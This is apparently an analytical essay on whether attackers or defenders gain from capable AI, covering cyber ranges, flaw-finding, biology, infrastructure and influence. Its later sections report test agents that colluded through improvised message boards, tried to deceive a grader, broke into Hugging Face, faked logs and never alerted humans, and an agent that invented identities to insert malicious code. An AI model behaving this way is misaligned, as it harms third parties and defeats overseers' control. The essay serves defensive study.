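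The more important difference from the intruder's dilemma is that nobody was looking for the intruder, because the range had no active defenders or defensive software. Models started with access to the network, and AISI imposed no penalty for actions that would have set off alarms. A wrong move therefore used up some of a model's tokens, but the model could usually try something else. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them. The results measure how well a model can work through a chain of attack steps when it can retry after mistakes, but not whether it can avoid detection.

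A rough calculation can add the risk of detection to these results. Suppose a model would complete the 32-step chain in 6 of 10 attempts on a network with no defenders. If defenders had a 2 per cent chance of noticing and expelling the model at each step, its success rate would fall to 31 per cent. At 5 per cent per step it would fall to 12 per cent, and at 10 per cent to 2 per cent. Monitoring can therefore be fairly poor at each step and still stop most long attacks, provided that the steps give independent chances of detection and that somebody acts on the alarm.

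Later models got further. By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had nearly completed the full simulation, according to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. AISI noted that its ranges still lacked active defenders and penalties for triggering alerts. The Decoder puts the cost of one 100-million-token run at about $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, a less capable model that anyone can download. At these prices, money hardly limits the number of retries, so defenders have to limit them.

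### A better-defended network

In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described a much harder range. Zero Energy simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI gave it stronger security controls and didn't build in a route to the goal, so the models had to find their own. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had nearly finished the 32-step range, never succeeded.

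Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building the range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. The network had several passive obstacles, and two models got past all of them every time. This counts against any estimate of safety that rests on the number or quality of such obstacles alone.

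The test still does not show that either model could beat a defended network. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines but no security team, and that neither people nor AI systems responded to incidents. It also reports that AISI had disabled the models' safeguards against carrying out cyber attacks and turned off some of the usual Windows protections for technical reasons, and that a setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised on the test's design. Its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, said the results were no evidence that a model could evade a capable security operations team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

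The little evidence available suggests that AI models have improved more slowly at evasion than at other skills. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models, compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on separate sets of challenges. Success rose from 94 to 100 per cent in simulated network attacks and from 85 to 100 per cent in finding and exploiting software flaws, but only from 51 to 52 per cent in evasion. The exercises were short, so these scores do not measure the chance of escaping a real security team. But they suggest that the intruder's dilemma still constrains models that no longer find the other parts of an attack difficult.

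Evasion takes no skill if the monitoring is poor. When AISI had AI agents look for weaknesses in a test copy of its own systems, one basic commercial alerting product flagged none of their activity as a security event. One product's performance in one exercise is weak evidence about monitoring in general, but many organisations may own a similar product, and it would nominally count as a layer of defence.

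Defenders must also respond to an alarm before the attack is over. Help Net Security reports a median time of 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on Zero Energy, and Engadget reports that the fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes. A team that needs eight hours to investigate and shut out an intruder would have to detect the median run within 7.4 hours. It would be too late to stop the fastest run even if the alarm sounded at the first step.

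Automated defenders could respond sooner. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* added AI agents to simulated networks to strengthen the machines, watch for intruders and respond in real time. Attackers succeeded in 0 to 55 per cent of attempts, depending on the scenario, and the defenders stopped every attack in several configurations. A small, specialised model matched a leading model's defensive results in several scenarios and detected the attacker ten times faster in a complex company network. Where the attacker still succeeded 55 per cent of the time, a second attempt would raise its chance of succeeding at least once to 80 per cent, so the defenders would need to expel it after the first.

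## Which kinds of harm favour the attacker, and which the defender?

Expelling an intruder after one failed attempt is practical in some domains and nearly impossible in others. The *offence-defence balance* in a domain is the amount of resources defence takes relative to the attack it must stop. It depends heavily on the aggregation rule, because an attacker that needs one success is harder to stop than one that must build up damage gradually. It also depends on whether defenders can share their work, since anyone can copy a software fix but a guard protects only the gate where he stands.

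The balance can also shift when attackers and defenders both increase their effort in the same proportion. AI makes this important because it multiplies the effort each side can make.

### When both sides invest more

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked how an attacker's prospects change as both sides invest more. Their simplest example is a wall along a border. An attacker can walk round half a wall, so a defender that doubles its spending to complete the wall gets far more than twice the protection.

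They use the example of an invasion in which an army could attack at ten points, each with room for at most one division, and a defending force can stop an attacking force twice its size. The defender spreads its troops evenly because it does not know where the attack will come, while the attacker concentrates its troops. With one division on each side, the defender has a tenth of a division at every point, so 0.8 of the attacker's division gets through. With three divisions each, 1.2 get through. With five each, none do, because the defender has half a division at every point, which is enough to stop a full one.

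Software flaws follow a similar pattern. A *zero-day* is a flaw that the attacker knows about and the defenders do not. If a program has N flaws, and the attacker and the defenders find A and D of them at random, the attacker can expect to have A × (N − D)/N zero-days. For a program with 1,000 flaws, this gives:

| Flaws the defenders find | Expected zero-days if the attacker finds as many | Expected zero-days if the attacker finds a hundredth as many |
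|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 0.9 |
| 500 | 250 | 2.5 |
| 900 | 90 | 0.9 |
| 990 | 9.9 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

Growth on both sides helps the attacker until the defenders have found half the flaws, and helps the defenders after that. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this "offensive-then-defensive scaling".

The expected number of zero-days is a suitable measure of risk when the attacker profits from each one. If a single zero-day is enough for a catastrophe, an equally matched attacker stays dangerous until nearly every flaw has been found. When each side has found 999 of the 1,000 flaws, the attacker still has a zero-day 99.9 per cent of the time, because the two sides have probably missed different flaws. A large majority helps the defenders much more. If they find R times as many flaws as the attacker, the expected number of zero-days never exceeds N/(4R), so with 1,000 flaws a thousand-to-one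 majority keeps it at 0.25 or below. In the contest with pooled budgets, the risk also depended on the number of fronts relative to the majority's size, but growth on both sides could not reduce it, whereas here such growth eventually reduces the risk to zero.

In the model, the two sides' discoveries are unrelated and nobody adds new flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe find that if both sides instead tend to discover the same flaws, as they might with similar AI tools, the defenders benefit. New flaws matter more, because the defenders win in the long run only if they find flaws faster than programmers introduce them. Garfinkel and Dafoe also discuss security researcher Eric Rescorla's argument that searching for flaws achieves little because attackers rarely rediscover the ones defenders fix. In their model, his argument holds while both sides have found only a few flaws, but not once defenders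 have found most of them.

The pattern depends on defenders being able to cover everything an attacker could target. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt this is possible in missile defence, because interceptors would get in each other's way long before they formed a wall around a ship. Suppose the defender fires one interceptor at each missile and hits it 90 per cent of the time. On average, one missile in an attack of ten then hits the ship, and ten in an attack of a hundred. The chance that at least one gets through rises from 65 per cent to nearly 100 per cent. More investment on both sides helps only the attacker here, so in each domain much depends on whether the defenders have a finite task they could complete.

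### Software

The best evidence that defenders could complete the task comes from the Firefox browser. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that one release fixed 271 flaws found by an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found 22 flaws, including 14 of high severity. According to Anthropic, those 14 equal almost a fifth of the high-severity flaws Mozilla fixed in 2025.

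Mozilla argues that attackers used to have an advantage because a skilled person might spend months finding one flaw that no automated tool could detect, and one was enough for an attack. AI makes such flaws easier for defenders to find too. The company has seen no flaw that an elite human researcher could not have found, and concludes that "the defects are finite". It concedes that AI-written code could become too complex for people to understand, and could add flaws as fast as AI finds them.

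Finding 271 flaws does not show how many remain. The overlap between independent searches would give a better estimate. If two searches each find 200 flaws and only 20 flaws appear in both, the program probably contains about 2,000 in total. Mozilla also has a professional security team and software that updates itself, which many organisations lack.

Finding a possible flaw is only the first step in fixing it. In *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026) separate the cost of finding possible flaws from the costs of checking them and of fixing the flaws and releasing the fixes. Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 reports for $10,000. Checking each report takes an hour, one in ten is genuine, and each genuine flaw takes another 15 hours to fix, review and release. If an hour of work costs $100, each completed fix costs $2,600. Making the reports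 free would lower that only to $2,500. If the reports still cost $10,000 but only one in a hundred were genuine, each fix would cost $12,500.

An attacker could deliberately cause such a flood. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) points out that a language model can write a plausible false report in seconds, while an expert may need hours or days to reject it. It cites research estimating that the attacker's cost is about a thousandth of the defender's and that automated defences have a detection rate of around 62 per cent. Although a finished fix protects every user who installs it, the time reviewers spend on one report can't be used for another.

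A fix also shows attackers where the flaw was. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that the company normally keeps detailed reports private for several months to protect users who are slow to update. But the changed code is public, and AI models can work backwards from it to find the flaw. For *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (2026), Xiao, Abbott and colleagues at Anthropic gave models 18 Firefox fixes. Mythos Preview produced eight working attacks, the first in under an hour. The median fix was public for 19 days before its release to users.

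Xiao and colleagues attacked one component on its own instead of the full browser, and a real attacker would also have to find targets and avoid detection. Still, getting this result no longer requires a model that only selected partners can use. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, did the same with unreleased fixes for six versions of Firefox.

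Installation takes longer still. Microsoft's automatic update service, which Xiao and colleagues use as a fast example, typically takes seven days to offer a fix to 90 per cent of enrolled devices, and it forces a restart only on day 11. Most organisations are much slower. In data from the telecoms company Verizon, summarised in Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), 13,000 organisations had fully fixed only 26 per cent of the flaws on a US government list of those that attackers are known to use. That was down from 38 per cent a year earlier, and the median time to a full fix rose from 32 to 43 days. SecurityWeek reports that the median organisation had 50 per cent more of these flaws to fix, which may partly explain the worse results. The data predate the surge in AI-assisted discovery of flaws.

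Writing a fix follows the best-shot rule, which favours the defenders because one good fix is enough for everybody. But installation follows the weakest-link rule wherever one operator who installs the fix late could cause a catastrophe. An attack that needs many machines is easier to contain. The WannaCry worm of 2017 did its damage by spreading through the many computers that still lacked a fix Microsoft had released 59 days before the attack.

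Patching software also leaves attackers other ways in. Pesoli and colleagues cite Verizon's 2025 report, in which attackers got in through software flaws in 20 per cent of breaches, stolen passwords in 22 per cent and deceptive emails in 16 per cent. Even flawless software can't keep an attacker out if an employee gives away the password. By the 2026 report, however, software flaws had become the most common route.

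### A head start for defenders

AI companies can give defenders time by letting them use new models first. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes a programme with two levels of access for vetted defenders. Daybreak Blue removes the system-level filters that can block legitimate security work. Daybreak Red adds GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model trained to refuse fewer requests. On OpenAI's own test of advanced security tasks, GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95 per cent of requests, compared with 1.5 per cent for the ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol and 2 per cent for Sol under Daybreak Blue.

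The gap supports the complaint, reported in Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), that safeguards often get in defenders' way. OpenAI says it used the new model to find over 400 flaws that could give an attacker greater privileges, all in the core of one popular operating system. It also acknowledges the risks of misuse and misalignment, and requires identity checks, monitoring and, for individual accounts, hardware security keys. A deviant agent that took over an approved account would gain the same abilities as the defenders.

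The value of a head start depends on how long it lasts. The Chinese company Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks while selected security partners used the model, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Two weeks may be enough for a well-staffed company to fix its worst flaws, but the median organisation takes three times as long to install fixes. OpenAI says that reports of flaws protect nobody until somebody deploys the fix, according to ITPro's *OpenAI expands 'Daybreak' cyber program*.

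The weakest organisations may gain little even from a long head start. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes "trailing-edge organisations", poorly funded bodies with old systems that face stronger attackers but cannot adopt AI defences. OpenAI has committed $1 billion in subsidised access over six months to local governments, infrastructure operators, community banks and others. OpenAI is playing the role of the bank in Varian's example, which did the shop's security work. But access to a model is only part of that work, because someone still has to test each fix and restart the machines.

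*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models the race between attackers and defenders. In one version, the expected number of attacks stays finite only if attackers' activity grows more slowly than defenders discover flaws and more slowly than they patch them. The slower of the two defensive rates sets the limit, which is a weakest-link rule within the defence. In a numerical example, AI speeds up both sides, and patching becomes so fast that discovery becomes the bottleneck. Although the defenders have improved, the expected number of attacks goes from finite to unlimited.

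The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the balance between attackers and defenders in computer security as uncertain and partly dependent on choices about access, funding and standards. Later evidence suggests that defenders have good prospects where skilled developers maintain a program and it updates itself. Attackers still seem to have the advantage in the days or weeks before an update arrives, and for much longer on machines that are hard to patch.

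### Biology

A contagious pathogen multiplies after its release, so one success by one group could harm the whole world. The best-shot rule favours the attacker more clearly here than in any other domain. Defenders have to contain the outbreak while infections grow exponentially. If infections double every five days and nothing slows the spread, one case becomes about 64 in a month, a million in 100 days and a billion in 150 days.

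Vaccines have never come that fast. Scientists published the genome of the virus that causes covid-19 in January 2020, and regulators first authorised a fully tested vaccine about eleven months later. The G7 governments have since endorsed a target of 100 days. Even if developers met it, manufacturers would have only weeks to make and deliver billions of doses against a pathogen that spread at this speed. Detecting the outbreak a month sooner would give them more time, and the response would begin with 1/64 as many infections.

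Protective equipment can work sooner because people can store it in advance. An outbreak shrinks when each infected person infects fewer than one other on average. Suppose each infected person would otherwise infect three others, everyone mixes evenly, and a mask prevents 95 per cent of the infections its wearer would have caught. The outbreak then shrinks once about 70 per cent of people wear one. If each infected person would otherwise infect ten others, 95 per cent of people must wear one.

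The first case is much better for defenders than a weakest-link contest. Chains of infection would still die out if nearly a third of the population went without masks. Preventing a catastrophe, unlike eradicating smallpox, requires only enough total effort to stop infections from growing, although a very contagious pathogen leaves little room for failure.

Garfinkel and Dafoe leave pathogens to future work, but their reasoning suggests which defences could achieve full coverage. Defenders cannot prepare a vaccine for every possible pathogen, because there are too many and most vaccines work against only a few. But the number of people and buildings is finite, and good masks, ventilation and air filters work against many airborne pathogens, including unknown ones. Investment in these defences could therefore eventually favour defenders, just as safer programming languages can remove a whole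 class of software flaws at once.

The opposing view is that these defences exist mostly in theory. Many hospitals ran short of masks in 2020. A pathogen that spreads before it causes symptoms could reach many countries before anyone started wearing masks, and the workers who supply food, water and power would need protection for months. Prevention also has a weak link, because although companies that make DNA to order can check what customers ask for, a malicious customer needs to find only one that does not.

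No engineered pandemic has tested any of this, and natural outbreaks had no intelligent opponent directing them. Until countries have large stocks of equipment and much faster detection, biology probably favours the attacker more than any other domain does.

### Physical infrastructure

Damage to a power grid or a water system usually ends when engineers repair it, so the harm depends on recovery time as much as on the number of successful attacks. Suppose a country has 100 regional grids and an attacker disables one more every day. About two regions are without power at any time if each repair takes two days, and about 60 if each takes 60 days, so halving the repair time reduces outages as much as stopping half the attacks.

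Recovery can be quick if the equipment survives. In December 2015, hackers took over control systems at three Ukrainian electricity distributors and cut off about 225,000 customers. Staff went to the substations, operated the switches by hand and restored power within hours. In April 2025, a technical failure blacked out almost all of mainland Spain and Portugal. Operators restored most of the supply by the next morning, though no attacker was trying to stop them.

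Manual control is a valuable extra layer because it shares few causes of failure with the computers it replaces. It works only if the equipment still has manual switches and enough staff know how to use them, and a company that automates its operations may gradually lose both. Isolating a plant's controls from outside networks forces an attacker to get someone or something physically inside, so most remote attackers can't attack the controls at all. But operators often add connections later for maintenance, and each one can make remote attacks possible again.

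Several facts support a more pessimistic view. Xiao and colleagues note that industrial control systems and medical devices are among the slowest to receive fixes, because they can seldom be shut down and often depend on one supplier. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that defenders struggle to adopt AI tools in critical sectors without standard ways to check their quality. Attackers don't have this difficulty. Replacing large power transformers destroyed in an attack can take a year or more, and a long blackout would also stop the pumps, phones and fuel deliveries that repair crews need.

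A simultaneous attack would be the most dangerous. The calculation with 100 grids assumes one new failure a day, but a flaw in equipment that every region uses could disable all the grids at once. The regions would then run out of the spare parts and repair crews they share. Even so, this would be a catastrophe in the sense used here only if society could not recover, which probably requires either lasting physical destruction or attackers who keep interrupting the repairs. A few targets are exceptions, such as laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens and systems that control nuclear weapons. A single successful attack on one of these could do irreversible harm, so they deserve far stricter isolation than an ordinary power station.

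### Influence and economic power

Winning an election or dominating an economy usually takes accumulated effort. Suppose ten million people vote and the leading candidate is ahead by two percentage points. To reverse the result, an attacker has to persuade just over 100,000 of the leader's voters to switch to the runner-up. If one conversation in a hundred succeeds, that takes about ten million conversations. AI makes each conversation cheap, but opponents can use AI too.

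When the outcome depends on total effort, a misaligned agent with a small share of the resources has only a small effect. An agent with 0.1 per cent of all the resources spent on persuasion gets roughly 0.1 per cent of the influence, if its messages are no more convincing than anyone else's. With the same share in a contest where the defender must hold all 1,000 fronts, it would have at least an even chance of success.

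Economic power can compound, so time matters here too. An agent that starts with a thousandth of everyone else's wealth needs about ten doublings relative to them to catch up. Governments and competitors would have a decade to notice and respond if its relative wealth doubled every year, but less than a year if it doubled every month. The agent might also divide its wealth among companies that appear unrelated, so they could underestimate how far it had caught up.

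The total-effort rule fails when one person's decision is enough. An agent that persuades an administrator to hand over a password, or an official to open a secure laboratory, needs to succeed only once. The persuasion is then a step in an attack on computers or on a laboratory, and requiring two people to approve dangerous actions adds a layer of defence against it. Total effort may also stop protecting the majority once a group controls the courts, the army or the electoral rules, because that group can prevent others from reversing its victory. The argument that defenders have the advantage here rests mostly on how elections and markets work, and there is little direct evidence about capable AI agents that try to gain power.

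### Defences that work against several attacks

Some defences are useful in more than one of these domains, or against several attacks within one. Backups help after both software faults and sabotage, and a trained emergency team can respond to many kinds of accident. In the earlier example from Shojaeighadikolaei and Paarporn, a defender who could move resources between defences against two types of attack more than doubled the chance of a successful defence. Their model, published in August 2026, gives a general formula for that benefit.

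Let Y₁ and Y₂ be the attacker's budgets for the two types, X₁ the defender's specialist units, which work only against the first type, and X₂ its generalist units, which work against both. Each generalist unit counts as w units against the first type and as one full unit against the second. The defender sends a fraction s of the generalist resource against the first type and the rest against the second. What matters is the sum of the two ratios of attack to defence:

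α = Y₁/(X₁ + s·w·X₂) + Y₂/((1 − s)·X₂)

The defender chooses s to minimise α. Replacing nY/X with α in the earlier all-or-nothing formula then gives the chance that the defence holds.

Their numerical comparison uses the same attack budgets (3 and 1) and effectiveness (w = 0.8) as the earlier example, and varies the defender's resources. As a benchmark, it uses a defence in which the second resource works only against the second attack. Flexibility helped most when specialist resources were scarce. With ten generalist units, their formula gives the results in the first four columns below. The last column extends it to a resource that protects against both attacks at once, so that the defender does not have to divide it:

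| Specialist units | Defence holds, no flexibility | Defence holds, flexible | Generalist units moved to the first attack | Defence holds, fully shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 62% | 62% | 78% |
| 5 | 65% | 73% | 45% | 83% |
| 10 | 80% | 81% | 23% | 87% |
| 20 | 88% | 88% | 0% | 90% |

By Shojaeighadikolaei and Paarporn's formula, flexibility adds nothing once the specialist resource is more than about 1.5 times as large as the generalist one, because the defender then has no reason to move anything. Their description of flexibility as strictly better therefore does not always hold. Sharing still helps slightly in that case.

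The exact result has been proved only for two types of attack. For more types, there are proven upper and lower limits on the defender's chances. In a test with five types, these limits differed by less than 0.00000003, which suggests that the formula holds more generally. In the model, only the defender is flexible, but a capable AI agent could probably switch between types of attack too, which would reduce the defender's gain. A single failure in a shared defence, such as one monitoring system for every type of attack, can also weaken protection against all of them.

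The four domains differ in how far defenders can use shared protection and how much time they have to correct a failure:

| Domain | Aggregation rule | Is defence shared or used up? | Is the damage reversible? | How sure is the evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Best shot for an attacker that needs one machine, total effort for one that needs many | Fixes are shared, but review and installation use up staff time | Usually, unless the machine controls something dangerous | Good on discovery and patching delays, uncertain on the long-run balance |
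| Biology | Best shot for the attacker, total effort up to a threshold for the defenders | Warnings and vaccine designs are shared, but doses and masks are used up | Outbreaks end, but deaths are permanent | Weak, because no engineered pandemic has occurred |
| Physical infrastructure | Total effort, unless one flaw or one exceptionally dangerous site is enough | Mostly used up at each site, though regions can pool spare parts and crews | Usually within hours or days, but much more slowly if equipment is destroyed | Moderate for recovery from ordinary blackouts, weak for repeated attacks by AI |
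| Influence and economic power | Total effort, unless one person's decision is enough | Public warnings are shared, but investigation and persuasion use up effort | Usually, until the winner can block any challenge | Weak, because it rests mainly on theory |

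## Does one deviant agent stay alone?

The calculations so far all use a fixed number of deviant agents, but a deviant agent might persuade others to join it. In July 2026, agents in two separate sets of tests began helping each other, although their testers had meant them to work alone. In one case, about 700 agents joined an attack on a real company.

### The attack on Hugging Face

ExploitGym is a set of tests that measure how well an AI model can attack software. In each task, the agent must use one named flaw in a program to retrieve a secret piece of text, called the flag. OpenAI restarted these tests on 7 July and launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work in isolation and without direct internet access. By 13 July, hundreds of them had taken part in a break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

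The fullest account of the agents' behaviour is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). It was written by two employees of METR, which evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. They trace the attack to some ExploitGym tasks that were unintentionally impossible because the named flaw gives no route to the flag. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some noticed that they could leave notes for one another through a shared service for downloading software.

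On the evening of 8 July, one agent used this service to ask for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted messages there. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

Within hours the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. They did not simply submit it, because they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and believed a grader would fail any agent that had not used the named flaw. Hundreds of them spent days looking for ways to deceive this grader. OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have received full marks at once by submitting the flags.

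This search led to the attack on Hugging Face, where the agents hoped private datasets would show how the grader worked. Wijk and colleagues used AI to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, but did not have time to check the results in detail. Of these agents, 97 showed an interest in the grader, 89 in finding solutions or other agents' records, and 21 in helping their peers.

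OpenAI reports that the agents ran commands on 41 of the production workers that process Hugging Face's datasets. They also obtained credentials and some private data, and downloaded four private code repositories. The attack lost most of its force early on 12 July, when a large share of the agents stopped at the same time. Wijk and colleagues suspect that an outside process ended them, but do not know which. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July, and OpenAI linked its agents to the attack only a week later.

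In Chowdhury and Topolyan's contest, extra attackers add nothing, so all but one stay idle. Wijk and colleagues saw little sign of such free riding among these agents. One found working credentials and then a way to read private files, a second confirmed the method and published it to the others, and a third then ran its own commands on a server. Some agents even risked failing their own tasks to collect information that only the others could use.

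Wijk and colleagues believe that the group of agents reached some milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even with much more time. They are less sure how much the coordination helped overall. The agents never managed to deceive the grader in the period studied, and some experiments crashed the agents that ran them. One agent announced a risky step and gave the others about 40 seconds to object.

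There is also evidence that working as a group adds little by itself. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) cites an Anthropic experiment in which a coordinated group found about as many software flaws as separate agents that processed the same amount of text. Anderson, who works at the Cooperative AI Foundation, expects coordination to matter more in real attacks. A group can take more actions before defenders respond, and its members can combine discoveries that would be useless separately, as agents did at Hugging Face.

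### Did any agent object?

Many agents acknowledged in their reasoning that Hugging Face was outside their task, and some asked themselves whether the attack was ethical, but this rarely changed what they did. Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90 per cent soon joined in, though some may have taken part only briefly. One agent justified continuing on the grounds that its task was impossible and "peers doing it".

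Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that judged the activity malicious and stayed out of it. Another decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen credentials. A third, which had gained access to an email account, asked the others whether it could write to the owner of a private dataset. One of them vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), and the third agent did not send the email. So an objection could stop a step, at least when an agent asked for objections and waited for the answer.

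No agent alerted a human, though a search of all the records found three to six that considered it. According to the AI analysis, some thought reporting was not their job, and others saw no easy way to reach anyone and did not look for one.

The rest of the tens of thousands of agents did not intervene either, presumably because most never discovered the message board. The thousand-to-one calculation counts every aligned agent as a defender, but these agents were working on their own tests and were not guarding anything. A large majority of aligned agents strengthens the defence only if they can see an attack and can stop or report it.

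If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, the 700 attackers made up 3.5 per cent of them. That is well above the share of about 1 per cent at which the defence of 100 fronts has only an even chance of holding. But the test conditions made such behaviour much more likely than it would be in ordinary use. OpenAI had switched off its safeguards against cyber attacks to measure the models' full abilities. About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran a research model that the company had trained to be persistent and to collaborate, and had never planned to release. The others ran a publicly available model, GPT-5.6 Sol, with fewer safeguards than usual.

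OpenAI later measured how often models attack systems outside their task during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, this tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the models had the same instructions and software as the versions customers use. If the number of attackers fell in the same proportion, a test of the same size would still produce about seven. Seven agents might never find each other, but the argument about a single successful attack applies even to one agent acting alone.

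The evidence about motives is weaker than the evidence about events. The records were far too long for three people to read, so Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. The researchers found that these assistants often adopted the point of view of the agents they were reviewing, and could not rule out that the assistants had misled them. In about 7 per cent of the records, agents had also faked small parts of the log, apparently to test whether they could.

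### A maintainer who refused

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a smaller incident later the same month. In ten of its 122 tests of agents' hacking skills, an agent took unauthorised action on the live internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol with its cyber safeguards disabled. These counts alone do not show which model is more prone to such behaviour, because they also depend on how often AISI tested each one.

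In the most serious case, an agent running Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to an open-source project, where anyone can read the code and propose changes. It invented online identities to persuade the project's maintainer to accept the change. CIR Magazine's *AI agents cross test boundaries in govt assessment* reports that the maintainer rejected the code and that AISI found no evidence of harm outside the test. According to AISI's technical paper, as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, it is uncertain how far the model recognised that it was dealing with real people.

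The maintainer was a different kind of defence from the software around the agent, and worked where AISI's own restrictions had failed. But we can't infer much from one refusal about how other maintainers would respond. An agent that needs to get malicious code into only one of a thousand projects can keep looking for a less careful reviewer.

Agents took unauthorised action in ten of 122 runs, or about 8 per cent. If runs were independent, another ten would have a 57 per cent chance of including at least one such case. But the runs were not fully independent. Anderson reports that Mythos 5 agents coordinated with agents in other runs through public code repositories and used accounts that other agents had created.

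Something similar happened at OpenAI on 19 July. Agents running a different research model found secret keys that earlier agents had left in the shared software service, and used them to regain administrator access. An agent can therefore help later agents even after it has stopped running.

### Did the behaviour spread, or did the agents share a cause?

The number of deviant agents can grow because one persuades another, or because something they share, such as their training or surroundings, turns many of them at once. Either way, many agents would end up doing the same harmful thing, but the two causes call for different defences. Keeping agents apart can slow persuasion, but it does nothing about a flaw that every copy already has.

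Some of the evidence from Hugging Face suggests that agents persuaded one another. Agents cited their peers' behaviour as a reason to continue, and some recruited others for risky experiments and pressured those that hesitated. The share of message-board agents taking part in the attack rose from about 20 per cent to over 90 per cent after one of them confirmed that it could read private files.

Anderson points out, however, that an agent was unlikely to find the message board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat. The messages may therefore have given a new target to agents that were already misbehaving, without corrupting any that would otherwise have behaved well.

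The case for a shared cause is stronger. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks (22 per cent). Those tasks made up 93 per cent of the ones agents discussed on the message board. By these figures, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to take part.

Agents also invented the message board more than once. They had left each other notes in May, during training. OpenAI erased these messages when it replaced the shared service on 6 July. Its security leaders had not grasped the messages' importance. Two days later, agents set up two new boards about five hours apart, and the agent that started the second did not know about the first. The repeated invention suggests that the agents shared a tendency and met the same obstacle.

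OpenAI traces the tendency to training. It trains its models to divide up work using an official collaboration tool, and believes that some then carried this behaviour over to channels they improvised. When this helped them complete a task, training reinforced it. In one training run that contributed to the research model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to share, became much more common.

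A shared cause changes the odds in a way that averages hide. Suppose that each of 1,000 agents has a 0.1 per cent chance of becoming deviant:

| | Each agent turns independently | One cause turns all of them or none |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of deviants | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of at least one | 63% | 0.1% |
| Chance of at least ten | about 1 in 9 million | 0.1% |

If one deviant agent is enough to cause a catastrophe, independent failures are far more dangerous than correlated ones, because they make it likely that there is at least one deviant. If an attack takes ten or more agents, nearly all the danger comes from a shared cause of failure. A company that runs thousands of copies of one model is therefore less likely to have a lone deviant, but more likely to face a mass defection, than one that runs thousands of unrelated models with the same average failure rate. A mass defection may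 leave no aligned majority to defend anything, and a monitor that runs the same model could fail along with the agents it watches.

Anderson argues that developers underestimate this danger. Many safety arguments rest on evidence that current models do not pursue a consistent hidden goal across situations. But hundreds of agents at OpenAI did not need such a goal to behave in the same harmful way. It was enough that many of them faced the same situation, an impossible task with a way to cheat.

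Experiments on persuasion between agents have so far been more reassuring. Anderson reports that Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) studied how misaligned ideas spread between agents and found that the risk is currently easy to mitigate. He adds that the result may be partly due to the difficulty of simulating the ideas that would emerge and spread in a large group. He also mentions work by Weckbecker and colleagues (2026) on traits that pass through hidden associations in ordinary text. Such traits would be much harder to filter out, because the messages that carry them can look harmless.

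### Groups that do harm without a deviant member

Agents that would each behave well alone can also cause harm as a group. *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams whose members had different roles and could message each other. In each of the 12 tasks, a business goal conflicted with an ethical one. In ten, the agents acted as consultants to a simulated client, in situations based on enforcement actions by US federal agencies. In the other two, they wrote software, such as a news recommender that had to attract views without spreading misinformation.

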